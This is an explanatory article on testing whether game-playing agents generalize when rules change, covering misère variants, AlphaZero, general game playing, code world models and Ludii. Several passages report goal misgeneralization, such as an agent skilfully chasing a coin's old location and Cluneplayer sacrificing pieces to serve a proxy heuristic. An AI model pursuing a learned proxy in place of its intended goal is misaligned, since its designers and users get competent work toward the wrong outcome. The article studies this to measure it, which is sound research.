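# Changing the rules of games to test whether AI agents generalize

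## What does it mean to change a game's rules, and what would count as generalizing?

Researchers use rule-change experiments to find out what a game-playing program, called an agent, has learned. They train the agent on one game until it plays well, then change the rules or give it a game it hasn't played before, and study how it plays. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out moves and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, such as one point per win.

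A high score on the original game shows that the training worked on that game. It doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other rules, or which goal the agent is pursuing, since other goals may have earned the same reward as the intended one during training. Under changed rules, an agent may pursue the new goal, pursue the old one just as skilfully as before, or stop playing well. Games are convenient for telling these outcomes apart because a computer can run their rules exactly. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out that a researcher can vary a rule and keep the rest of the test the same.

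### The parts of a game

A game here has five parts: a starting state s₀, a rule A(s) that gives the legal moves in state s, a transition function T(s, a) that gives the state following move a, a set E of final states in which the game ends, and a payoff u that assigns each player a score at the end.

Notations for describing games to computers have nearly the same contents. Every description in the Game Description Language, a logic-based notation, declares the players' roles, the initial state, the legal moves, the transition function, the terminating conditions and the goal function, according to *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015). In the formal semantics in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025), the goal is a separate list of triples, each meaning that player p receives value v in state S. A programmer can therefore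 rewrite the goal without changing the moves.

In tic-tac-toe, for example, the starting state is an empty grid of nine cells. A legal move is to choose any empty cell, and the transition function puts the player's mark there and passes the turn. The game ends when someone completes one of the eight lines of three or when the grid is full. The payoff is +1 for the player who completed a line, −1 for the opponent, and 0 for both players if nobody did.

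The misère version of a game turns its winning condition into a losing one, so in misère tic-tac-toe the player who completes a line loses. The payoff changes from u to −u, and everything else stays the same, including which boards result from which moves and when play stops.

In *Hypercube Tic-Tac-Toe* (2002), Golomb and Hales note that ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw with best play, and they prove that the first player can secure at least a draw in the misère game, where completing a line loses. She takes the centre, then always marks the cell diametrically opposite her opponent's last move. She can never complete a line through the centre, because each one contains a pair of opposite cells split between the two players. Any other line she might complete is the mirror image of one her opponent has already completed, which would have ended the game. According to *Tic-tac-toe, the other way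 around!* (2014), in the mathematics magazine Plus, the misère game is also a draw if both sides play optimally.

### Which part changes

A level shift changes only the map, starting position or layout of a game and keeps the rules the same. Examples are tic-tac-toe that starts with two marks on the grid and a video game with a new maze.

A change of board size counts as a level shift if the wording of the rules stays the same, as with "complete a full line" on a larger grid, but it can greatly change what counts as good play. On a 2×2 grid, the first player always wins with her second mark. On a 5×5 grid, the second player can force a draw with a simple strategy described by Golomb and Hales. She pairs off cells in advance so that each line contains its own pair, and whenever the opponent takes one cell of a pair, she takes the other. The mirror strategy for the misère game on a 3×3 grid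 works unchanged on 5×5 but fails on 4×4, which has no centre cell.

A rule shift changes which moves are legal, what they do, or what counts as winning. For example, if marks in tic-tac-toe fell to the lowest free cell of their column, the moves would change but the goal would not. A goal shift is a rule shift that changes only what counts as winning, as the misère variant does. Molfetta and colleagues built a broader set, with nine variants for each of five base games. Each variant changes a local rule about scoring, openings, movement or winning but keeps the board's layout and the number of possible actions the same.

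*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a general reinforcement learning framework for such families of tasks. Each environment has a context, a setting that stays fixed during one play-through and may differ in the next. The context can determine the starting state, the effects of actions, the reward, or how the environment looks to the agent. The survey lists reward variation among the settings that were underexplored at the time. In the terms used here, the benchmarks of the time had plenty of level shifts and few goal shifts.

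The framework also distinguishes situations that an agent has not seen from situations that are out-of-distribution, meaning that the training process could not have produced them. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, generates its levels from numbered seeds. The standard test trains an agent on 200 levels and then evaluates it on the full range. The agent has never seen most of the test levels, but they are not out-of-distribution, because they come from the same generator as the training levels. Misère tic-tac-toe is out-of-distribution for an agent that has practised only the ordinary game, but it is an unusual case because each board is familiar and only the link between board and payoff is new.

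### How an agent meets the new rules

The strictest test is zero-shot transfer, in which the agent plays the changed game with no further training on it. Kirk and colleagues also rule out any data from the test setting. A milder test allows fine-tuning, in which the network trained on the old game is trained further on the changed one. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on board games that differed in size, shape, victory condition or piece types. Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it may come from the new training rather than from what the agent learned on the old game.

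An agent can also adapt during play without any change to its network, by using the record of what has happened so far to choose its moves. Kirk and colleagues' definition of a zero-shot test permits this, because it lets an agent act on the whole history of the current play-through.

The experimenter must also decide whether to state the new rules or let the agent discover them, and for goal shifts this is the most important decision. A network whose only input is the board will output the same move in ordinary and misère tic-tac-toe, because its input is the same in both. If it loses the misère game, the loss results from the test's design and is not evidence about how the network generalizes. A goal shift tests generalization only if the agent can find out the new goal from a written rule, program code it can consult, or payoffs it can observe.

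An agent that has a way to learn the context may not use it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports earlier work by Benjamins and colleagues, who found that agents given the context as part of their observations did not always do better than agents that trained across many contexts without seeing it.

### Three outcomes and one score

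*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of generalization. An agent shows capability generalization if it still acts skilfully in a new situation, whatever it is pursuing, and goal generalization if it still pursues what its designers intended. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent's capabilities generalize but its goal does not. Such an agent might dodge every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. In a goal shift, the intended goal is the new one, provided the agent has a way to learn about it.

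The following misère position, with X to move, shows the difference on a single board.

```
O  O  .
O  X  .
.  X  X
```

Bottom-left completes the bottom row for X, which immediately wins the ordinary game but loses the misère game. The right misère move is middle-right, because O must then fill one of the two remaining cells, and either one completes a line for O. Top-right also loses the misère game, but more slowly, because O replies at middle-right and X must then fill bottom-left.

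A skilful player with the new goal therefore always picks middle-right, and a skilful player with the old goal always picks bottom-left. A player who has lost all skill and moves at random picks each open cell a third of the time. Against a competent opponent, the old-goal player always loses from here and the random player loses two games in three. Those records can easily look the same over a short match, and a player whose skill has broken down in some less random way might also lose every game. The moves can distinguish these cases even when the scores are the same, but not every move is informative. For example, an agent that opens in the centre may have either goal, because the centre is attractive in the ordinary game, where it lies on four of the eight lines, and is also the first step of the mirror strategy.

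A middling score can also mislead. Two perfect players of the ordinary game block each other to a draw. The same moves still produce a draw under misère rules, even though neither player considered the new goal.

Researchers often report the generalization gap, which is the average reward in training conditions minus the average reward in test conditions. Kirk and colleagues warn that a random player has a gap of about zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little if the two reward functions are not comparable. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four, shows how large this second problem can be. Under perfect play, the first player wins the ordinary game, while *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (2024) reports that the second player wins the reversed game, in which lining up four loses. A perfect first player facing a perfect opponent would therefore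 go from winning every game to losing every game, even though it pursued the right goal and played equally well in both versions.

Langosco and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by counting different failures separately. Their agent had learned a platform game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. They recorded how often the agent died or got stuck and, when the coin was moved, how often it missed the coin and ran on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly classifies a failure as one of capability if the model is not capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting.

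### Where the goal is stored

How an agent behaves after a goal shift depends on where its goal is stored. The goal may be in rules that the program consults while it plays, in the learned weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), or in both, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no knowledge of them beyond the rules.

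AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. A policy network gives each move in a position a probability, and a value network estimates who will win. AlphaZero merges the two into one network that outputs the move probabilities **p** and the value v. The search then chooses a move by simulating possible continuations. Each simulation favours moves that have rarely been tried, that have a high probability under **p**, and that have led to positions with good values. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. The share of simulations that went through each move gives an improved set of probabilities, **π**.

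Training is a loop of self-play. The weights θ start at random. The program plays both sides of a game and picks each move by search. When the game ends, the rules score the final position as z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result, the second moves the suggested moves towards those the search ranked higher, and the third keeps the weights small. New games then use the latest weights, and this continues for 700,000 steps. In chess this took about 44 million games.

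The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can play three different games. That generality belongs to the algorithm, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. The chess network can't be tested on shogi without modification, because it has outputs for 4,672 possible moves on an 8×8 board, whereas the shogi network has 11,259 on a 9×9 board.

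The payoff affects AlphaZero's play through both the search and the network's weights. Silver and colleagues state that the search uses the rules to simulate positions, detect the end of a game and score simulations that reach it. The weights also reflect the payoff because training fitted them to millions of results under the old rules. If a researcher switched the rules to misère without changing the weights, the network would still recommend bottom-left in the position above. The search would simulate that move, receive −1 from the rules and direct more simulations to middle-right. Tic-tac-toe is short enough for the search to reach the end from any position. In chess, most simulations stop well before the end of the game and rely on the network's value estimate, which still reflects the old goal. A chess agent would therefore probably play for the old goal in the opening and the new one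 near the end.

A policy network that plays without search relies only on its weights. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, does search, but with learned dynamics, as Molfetta and colleagues note, so even its predictions of what a move will do come from training on the old game. Better predictions do not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model of what its actions do and another of how much reward they bring. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is biased, the agent becomes more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

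Language models can receive the new goal as text, but their learned associations with words such as "winner" can interfere with applying it. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed 14 models that accept images finished boards and asked who had won or lost, under either the ordinary or the reversed rule. On tic-tac-toe, they answered correctly 65.7% of the time under the ordinary rule and 55.5% under the reversed one, where guessing would give 50%. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented tags KAP and POM, the models did almost as well under the reversed rule (63.9%) as under the ordinary one (64.8%). The gap returned when the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome.

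Alam tested only how models read a rule, since they never had to choose a move, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. Still, one result distinguishes a model that is following the old goal from one that has lost skill. In Reversi, the player with more pieces normally wins. The small model Molmo2-4B was right 65.1% of the time under this rule and 22.2% under the reversed one. That is too far below 50% to be guessing, so the model was mostly still applying the old rule.

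## How can a program play a game it has only just been given the rules of?

A program can play an unfamiliar game by working from the written rules instead of relying on what it learned from an earlier game. Researchers call this general game playing. The most successful programs use the rules to simulate many possible continuations, then choose the move with the best results. The rules include the payoff, so such a program can play toward the new goal from its first move.

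### From Metagame to the Stanford competition

The idea began with a criticism of chess programs in Pell's *METAGAME* (1992), which argued that when a program wins at one game, the credit may belong to the programmer who analysed that game. Pell imagined a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unknown game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money each time the program wins. Using the best chess program would help only if the game turned out to be chess. Searching many moves ahead would apply to more games, but someone would still have to work out which positions are worth reaching.

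Pell proposed a tournament on games that no entrant had seen. A publicly available program would generate them, so researchers would know what kind of game to expect but could not prepare for any particular one. The generator in Pell's *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* randomly picks the board size, piece complexity and types of movement, within a class broad enough to include most aspects of chess, shogi and checkers. Pell's *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* also includes losing versions of chess and checkers, so this research involved reversed goals early on.

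Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, built METAGAMER, a player for this class of games. It calculated how much each piece was worth from the game's rules, without learning from experience. Its piece values resembled those that experts use in known games, and it played new games competitively the first time it played them.

*The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes a regular contest of the same name that began in 2005. A group at Stanford University is its main organizer. A server sends each program the rules of the game, the program's role and two time limits, one for the period between receiving the rules and the first move (the start clock) and one for each move (the play clock). The games are often variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards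 in parallel. Eleven teams from six countries entered in 2012.

### The Game Description Language

Programs in the competition receive each game's rules in the Game Description Language, the logic-based notation introduced above. The fragment below describes part of tic-tac-toe. Variables start with a question mark, `<=` means "if", and comments follow a semicolon.

```
(role x) (role o)
(init (cell 1 1 empty))        ; likewise for the other eight cells
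(init (turn x))                ; X moves first

(<= (legal ?p (put ?r ?c))     ; player ?p may mark a cell if
    (true (cell ?r ?c empty))  ;   the cell is empty
    (true (turn ?p)))          ;   and it is ?p's turn

(<= (next (cell ?r ?c ?p))     ; a cell will hold ?p's mark if
    (does ?p (put ?r ?c)))     ;   ?p marks it now

(<= terminal (full_line ?p))        ; a full line ends the game
(<= (goal ?p 100) (full_line ?p))   ; and its owner scores 100
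```

A program starts from the `init` facts and uses the `legal` rules to list the available moves. It records each player's choice as a `does` fact, then applies the `next` rules to get the new position. Anything that no rule establishes is false, so the complete description needs further rules to keep old marks in place and pass the turn. It must also define `full_line`. In this language all players move at every step, and a player waiting for a turn makes an empty move.

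The `goal` rules give each player a score from 0 to 100, and the misère version only swaps the two players' scores for a completed line.

Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, note that the competition scrambles every name except the keywords, so a program can't recognize tic-tac-toe from a word like `full_line`. The invented tags in Alam's study similarly kept language models from relying on the word "winner". Researchers have also asked language models to simulate games written in the Game Description Language. Ludii, covered in the next section, uses a different notation.

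### Choosing a move by simulation

The first winners of the competition looked some moves ahead and used general rules of thumb, such as how many legal moves each player had, to score the positions they reached. Cluneplayer, the 2005 champion, used the start clock to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each rule of thumb. Genesereth and Björnsson describe how this went wrong in the 2006 final, which was a checkers variant with forced moves. Cluneplayer had given heavy weight to limiting its opponent's options, and the best way it found to do that was to give away its own pieces, usually with no chance of recapturing. The game's rules stated the correct goal, but Cluneplayer still pursued a proxy because its search relied on the rules of thumb to judge unfinished games.

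CadiaPlayer, which Björnsson and Finnsson built at Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 without scoring unfinished positions at all. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of positions in memory and repeats four steps until the time runs out:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree, using a formula to choose among them.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it.
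3. Play legal moves from there, at random in the basic version, until the game ends, and look up each player's score in the `goal` rules.
4. Use these scores to update the average for every move on the path through the tree.

The formula in the first step is known as UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In state s it chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

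Q(s, a) is the average score that move a has produced so far. N(s) counts the simulations that have passed through s, and N(s, a) counts those that then chose a. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second adds a bonus for moves rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. Björnsson and Finnsson set it to 40, for scores from 0 to 100. The search chooses any untried move before the others.

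The misère position from the previous section, with X to move, makes a small example.

```
O  O  .
O  X  .
.  X  X
```

The first three simulations try each move once. As before, bottom-left loses at once and scores 0, while middle-right always wins and scores 100. After top-right the result depends on O's random reply. Suppose O picks bottom-left and completes a line, which gives X 100. Top-right and middle-right are now level. Suppose the fourth simulation tries top-right again and O this time replies at middle-right, so X has to complete a line and scores 0. The search then has these figures:

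| Move | Average Q | Tries N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-right | 100 | 1 | 47.1 | 147.1 |
| Top-right | 50 | 2 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Bottom-left | 0 | 1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

The bonus is 40 × √(ln 4 / 1) = 47.1 for a move with one try and 40 × √(ln 4 / 2) = 33.3 for a move with two. The fifth simulation therefore goes to middle-right, the correct move. The bonus for bottom-left grows slowly while the search tries other moves, and bottom-left gets its second try after roughly 800 simulations.

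Random play gives top-right an average score of about 50, although a competent opponent would always beat that move. The search corrects this error once the positions after top-right are in the tree, because it then also uses the formula to choose O's replies, based on O's scores. O scores 100 by replying at middle-right and 0 by replying at bottom-left, so the simulated O increasingly chooses middle-right and the average for top-right falls towards 0.

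### Why CadiaPlayer could play any game

All four steps need only the rules of the game. The `legal` and `next` rules generate the simulated play, `terminal` stops it, and `goal` scores it. CadiaPlayer could therefore run the same code on any game written in the language. Björnsson and Finnsson contrast this with learned formulas for scoring positions, which may leave out what matters in an unfamiliar game and even make an agent "strive for the wrong objectives".

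The 2007 preliminaries covered more than 40 types of game. In the second half, CadiaPlayer scored over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals scored well under 70%. To test the value of the UCT formula, Björnsson and Finnsson matched a UCT player against two simpler simulation players that didn't use it, only one of which kept a tree. They played eight two-player games, including Othello, checkers and Connect Four, with 250 games per match. UCT's average win rate was between 75% and 89%, depending on the game. A player with twice the thinking time of an identical opponent won between 63% and 78% of their games.

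The method had weaknesses too. In some chess-like games, random play went on for so long that few simulations fitted into the time limit. In difficult single-player puzzles, random play rarely found a solution. The program was also too optimistic about positions with only one good reply, as with top-right above. Björnsson and Finnsson saw this in Breakthrough, where each side races to reach the opponent's back row. They therefore recorded how well each move had done across all positions and chose the more successful moves more often in the random phase. The improved player beat the original in 89% of Breakthrough games but only 49% of Connect Four games, where a move's value usually depends on the position.

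### What a goal shift does to a searcher

If the position above appeared in ordinary tic-tac-toe, bottom-left would score 100 in every simulation and middle-right would score 0. CadiaPlayer would choose bottom-left without any change to its code. It would not carry over a preference from the misère game, because it starts a new process for every match and builds its statistics from the current game's scores.

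A new winning condition could still make CadiaPlayer weaker. Games may take longer, which leaves time for fewer simulations, and more positions may have only one good reply, where random play is a poor guide. CadiaPlayer might then lose most of its games while still pursuing the right goal. Cluneplayer failed differently, by pursuing a goal that wasn't in the rules. A search program avoids that kind of failure only to the extent that it judges moves by the results of finished games.

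CadiaPlayer is evidence that an agent can adopt a new goal without practice if it consults the goal for each decision. Björnsson and Finnsson hand-coded the connection between the `goal` rules and the choice of move, so the program gives no evidence that training produces such an agent. Training on a single goal never rewards a network for checking what the goal is.

### Training a network for each new game

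*Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) uses a learned network to play games whose rules arrive at the last minute. AlphaZero's designers had shaped its networks by hand for particular boards, and the algorithm assumed two directly opposed players who take turns. The paper's system, Generalized AlphaZero, builds its network automatically from the game description and drops those assumptions.

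The program converts the game's description into a propositional network, a circuit of true-or-false nodes that calculates which moves are legal and what they lead to. A neural network takes the value of every node as input, and the games tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes. Each layer is half the size of the previous one, down to 50 units. The network then splits into a separate branch for each player, which outputs that player's move probabilities and an expected score between 0 and 1. Each player tries to raise only its own score, so the same design works for opponents and teammates.

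Training follows AlphaZero's self-play loop, but the target for the expected score changes from the final result z to rz + (1 − r)q, where q is the search's estimate at that point in the game. Goldwaser and Thielscher compared r = 0, 0.5 and 1 on Connect Four, and r = 0.5 worked best. When the target was the final result alone (r = 1), one bad move late in a game could give a good position a low score. The network learned faster at first from the search estimate alone (r = 0), but later forgot more of what it had learned.

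The researchers tested the trained agent in sets of 50 games against a plain UCT player, with two seconds per move. In Breakthrough, it won 49 or 50 of the 50 games after 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. UCT did only slightly better when both players had the same number of simulations, so the agent's advantage did not come mainly from speed. The agent did considerably worse in Connect Four, even though the researchers had tuned their settings on a slightly larger version of that game. They suggest that Breakthrough suits a network better because it offers about 16 moves per turn, compared with just under 7 in Connect Four.

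The other two games had three players. In a version of Pacman, the network learned to play the two ghosts well but was less convincing as Pacman, who has the harder job of evading them. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, a team of trained agents never outperformed a team of UCT players. Goldwaser and Thielscher attribute this to coordination, since three identical UCT players tended to make matching moves.

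Training time was the main obstacle to competing. Start clocks were typically ten minutes, while learning took about five hours to level off in Babel and seven in Pacman. In Breakthrough, an hour of training was enough to beat UCT comfortably.

Generalized AlphaZero starts training from scratch after it receives a game's rules, so its weights reflect the current game's goal rather than an outdated one. Its results therefore can't show what a trained network does when the rules change. In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher studied this by starting from networks trained on related games, including variants in which all winning states became losing ones. They found that transfer can greatly reduce training time, especially when the starting network has learned from several expert networks. They expected a network that kept its old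 output layer to repeat its old behaviour at first, so for less similar games they proposed resetting that layer to random values.

### Letting a language model write the rules as a program

Until recently, someone had to write a formal description of a game before a general game player could start. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write it instead. Their system receives the rules in ordinary English and records of five games between random players. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a Python program, called a code world model, that simulates the game. The system checks the program against each step of the recorded games, including the legal moves, the resulting state and the rewards. If a check fails, the system sends the error message to Gemini, which tries again, up to 500 times. A tree search then uses the finished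 program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

Such programs have much the same parts as a formal game description. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions they need, including `get_legal_actions`, `apply_action` and `get_rewards`, which serve the same purposes as `legal`, `next` and `goal` in the description.

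Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, including four they invented so that no model could have been trained on them. The new games were generalized versions of tic-tac-toe and chess, plus two games with hidden information, Quadranto and Hand of War. The code world model's opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly and a search that used the true game code. The table combines 100 matches as first player with 100 as second, for the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw. Results are wins–losses–draws for the code world model.

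| Game | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wins by Gemini's forfeit | Against search with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
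| Hand of War (new) | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |

The code world model matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, but some of its wins were forfeits. A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or failing to return a valid one, and the arena did not list the legal moves. The perfect records in backgammon and generalized chess therefore mostly show that Gemini could not follow the rules. The results in Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search improved the quality of play. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so the margins may not hold against its successors.

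Matches against a search that uses the game's true code show how much playing strength was lost in translating the rules into Python. Lehrach and colleagues judge the two searchers about equally good in the games without hidden information. Four of those five results fit this, but in backgammon the code world model lost 185 of 200 games, even though the programs predicted 99.9% of test transitions correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) also distinguishes between predicting accurately and being good enough for play. In its replication on Connect Four, search with a fully accurate program beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1, and all the paper's runs cost about $2 in total.

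Games with hidden information caused more trouble. In these games, the search also needs code that guesses what the player can't see, such as the opponent's cards. In Hand of War, the code world model lost more games than it won even against a player that moved at random, and 50 of its 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits. Gin rummy has an intricate scoring procedure, and after 500 attempts the programs still got at least a fifth of test transitions wrong. The system outscored Gemini in gin rummy only because Gemini forfeited nearly every match, and the system forfeited 94% of its matches against the search that used the game's true code.

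Translating the rules into code also creates a new way for a search program to get the wrong goal. The recorded games test only the rules that came into play, and five random games may never reach an unusual way of winning. If the language model misread such a rule, perhaps because a familiar game has a different one, the code could pass every check and the search would skilfully pursue the wrong goal. This is a reasonable concern for misère games, because models in Alam's study confused reversed winning conditions with ordinary ones. The error would come from translation, not from a goal left over from practice, and a programmer could find it by reading the reward function.

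### Searching for a better search

A language model can also produce the search method. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) divides a player into two parts. The mechanism, which is the same for all games, controls how the player explores the tree and combines results. The knowledge part, which is specific to one game, suggests promising moves and estimates the value of unfinished positions. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly proposed changes to the code of both parts, and automated matches determined which versions to build on.

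A mechanism might score well because of the knowledge it uses, so Li and colleagues compared each candidate with a standard search that used the same knowledge. The standard search was PUCT, the kind that AlphaZero uses. If PUCT scores F₀ in a game, the candidate scores F, and the best possible score is U, the candidate's rating is (F − F₀) / (U − F₀), the share of the possible improvement over PUCT that it achieved.

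One of the resulting mechanisms multiplies the exploration bonus by 1 + 0.05 ln |A|, where |A| is the number of legal moves. With 16 moves, the bonus rises by about 14%. It rises by a further 25% in games with hidden information. Removing individual changes had mixed effects in most tests, so the benefit seems to come from how the changes work together.

Li and colleagues developed the mechanisms on 50 games, then compared them with 15 established search methods on games not used in development. Every method had 50 milliseconds per move and the same knowledge. The new mechanisms ranked above PUCT in 62% of 19 held-out games designed by people, including Amazons and Hanabi, and in 70% of 360 games that a language model had turned from written rules into code. They ranked above plain UCT in 60% and 59% of these games, respectively. These are percentages of games, not of matches won. When trained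 neural networks supplied the knowledge for 17 games, the new mechanisms ranked above PUCT in 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

The held-out games differ from the development games in many rules at once, so these results concern unfamiliar games in general. They show that a method for exploring possible moves can carry over to new games without adjustment. Knowledge of a particular game did not carry over in the same way, so a language model had to write new knowledge for each held-out game from its rules.

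That knowledge limited how well the programs could play. Specialist engines at medium and high settings won nearly every game against them. Even against the weakest settings, the general players scored 32–41% in Othello but no more than 10% in 9×9 Go and 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that search improves on whatever evaluation a program uses but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

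## How does Ludii describe games, and how are new rules generated?

Ludii is a general game system, a program that reads a game's rules from a short text file and runs the game for people or search programs to play. A team led by Cameron Browne at Maastricht University developed it for the Digital Ludeme Project, which aimed to model the world's 1,000 most influential traditional games. The rules of many old games are uncertain, so the researchers needed software that let them try variants quickly. According to *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026), competitions that use Ludii have replaced those that used the Game Description Language.

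### Ludemes, Hex and Misère Hex

Ludii builds each game from ludemes, which are units of game-related information with names a player would recognize, such as `board`, `piece` or `hop`. In Hex, for example, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a parallelogram-shaped board of 11×11 hexagons. One player tries to link the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of pieces, and the other tries to link the left and right edges. The first to succeed wins. Draws are impossible because a full board always contains a winning chain.

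In the small board below, it is X's turn, and X is trying to connect the top to the bottom. Each cell touches its neighbours in the same row and the two nearest cells in each of the rows above and below.

```
.   .   .
  O   X   .
    X   .   O
```

X wins immediately by taking either the middle or the right-hand cell of the top row. In Misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses, so X would lose immediately by making either move.

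Slightly simplified, the description of Hex in ludemes looks like this:

```
(game "Hex"
  (players 2)
  (equipment {
    (board (hex Diamond 11))
    (piece "Marker" Each)
    (regions P1 (sites Top) (sites Bottom))
    (regions P2 (sites Left) (sites Right))
  })
  (rules
    (play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))
    (end (if (is Connected Mover)
             (result Mover Win)))    // Misère Hex: Win becomes Loss
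  )
)
```

The `play` rule defines the legal moves and their effects, and the `end` rule defines the final states and the payoff. Misère Hex changes one word of the payoff, so it is a goal shift.

The Game Description Language (GDL) also makes it easy to reverse a goal, but it has no built-in boards or lines, so every file must define them from scratch. In *Ludii*, Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019) compared the length of game descriptions in tokens, which are separate words and symbols. Tic-tac-toe takes 24 tokens in Ludii and 381 in GDL, while chess takes 548 in Ludii and 4,392 in GDL. Enlarging the tic-tac-toe board means changing one number in Ludii but many lines in GDL. Ludii's Hex file has 129 tokens, including options for the misère rule and for boards from 3×3 to 19×19.

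Ludemes also run faster. A program that uses logical rules has to work out by inference what is true after each move, whereas each ludeme corresponds to a piece of Java code that a programmer can optimize. Piette and colleagues counted how many random games each system could play per second on one processor core:

| Game | Game Description Language | Ludii | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 85,319 | 545,567 | 6 |
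| Reversi | 203 | 1,438 | 7 |
| Hex (9×9) | 195 | 21,987 | 113 |
| Chess | 0.06 | 14 | 233 |

The chess figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the rules were too large for the fastest logic-based method and the researchers had to use a slower one. Speed matters most for players that rely on simulation, like CadiaPlayer.

A drawback of Ludii is its large vocabulary, with a few thousand keywords compared with only a few in the Game Description Language. An entirely new kind of rule may also require new Java code. Ludii generates its grammar from its Java code, so new ludemes become part of the language automatically.

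The library had about 100 games in 2019 and 1,059 in early 2022. As of March 2026 it had more than 1,400, according to the current version of *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025).

### Giving every game the same kind of input and output

AlphaZero's designers had to set the shape of the network's inputs and outputs separately for each game, which makes it hard to move a network from one game to another. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) describes a single method for converting game states and moves into network inputs and outputs that works for any game in Ludii. Polygames is a framework that trains networks by self-play, much as AlphaZero does.

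The conversion first fits the board into a rectangular grid, with one column for each distinct horizontal coordinate among the board's cells and one row for each distinct vertical coordinate. The 3×3 Hex board, drawn as above, would need seven columns and three rows, and 12 of the 21 grid positions would be empty. In shogi, players keep captured pieces in a "hand" beside the board. The conversion adds a column for each hand and a blank column to separate them from the board, so the 9×9 board becomes a 12×9 grid.

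The network receives several such grids, called channels. Most games have one channel for each type of piece, with a 1 in every cell that holds that type and a 0 elsewhere. Games with stacked pieces, several counters on one cell, or betting have extra channels for those quantities. Further channels show whose turn it is.

On the output side, the conversion uses properties of each move to assign it a place in the network's output. The network gives each move a a score L(s, a) in position s, and the program turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities:

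P(s, a) = exp L(s, a) / Σ exp L(s, a′), where the sum runs over all legal moves a′.

The assignment is approximate, so two different moves sometimes share an output and the network can't tell them apart.

Because channels have similar meanings across games, a researcher can copy a trained network's weights to another game and match up the corresponding inputs and outputs. The transfer tests between board games mentioned earlier used this method, and the next section gives their results. However, the channels leave out the winning condition, so a network receives the same input for the same position in Hex and Misère Hex, as in the earlier tic-tac-toe example.

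### Faster systems

Training a network by self-play can take millions of moves, and Ludii runs on ordinary processors. Ludax uses a similar language of ludemes but compiles each game into code for graphics processors, which can run thousands of games in parallel. Todd and colleagues compared the two systems on ten games and found that Ludax was between about 3 times as fast (in English draughts) and 450 times as fast (in Hex) when Ludii also had to prepare input for a network. An agent learned Reversi from 57 million moves in about three hours on one graphics card.

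Ludax covers far fewer games than Ludii. It handles two-player board games without chance or hidden information, in which players place, move and capture pieces. It was designed partly to support transfer between games. In Connect Four, for instance, a Ludii player chooses a column, while a Ludax player chooses a cell, as in tic-tac-toe or Hex. The form of an agent's output therefore depends only on the board's size and the basic type of move.

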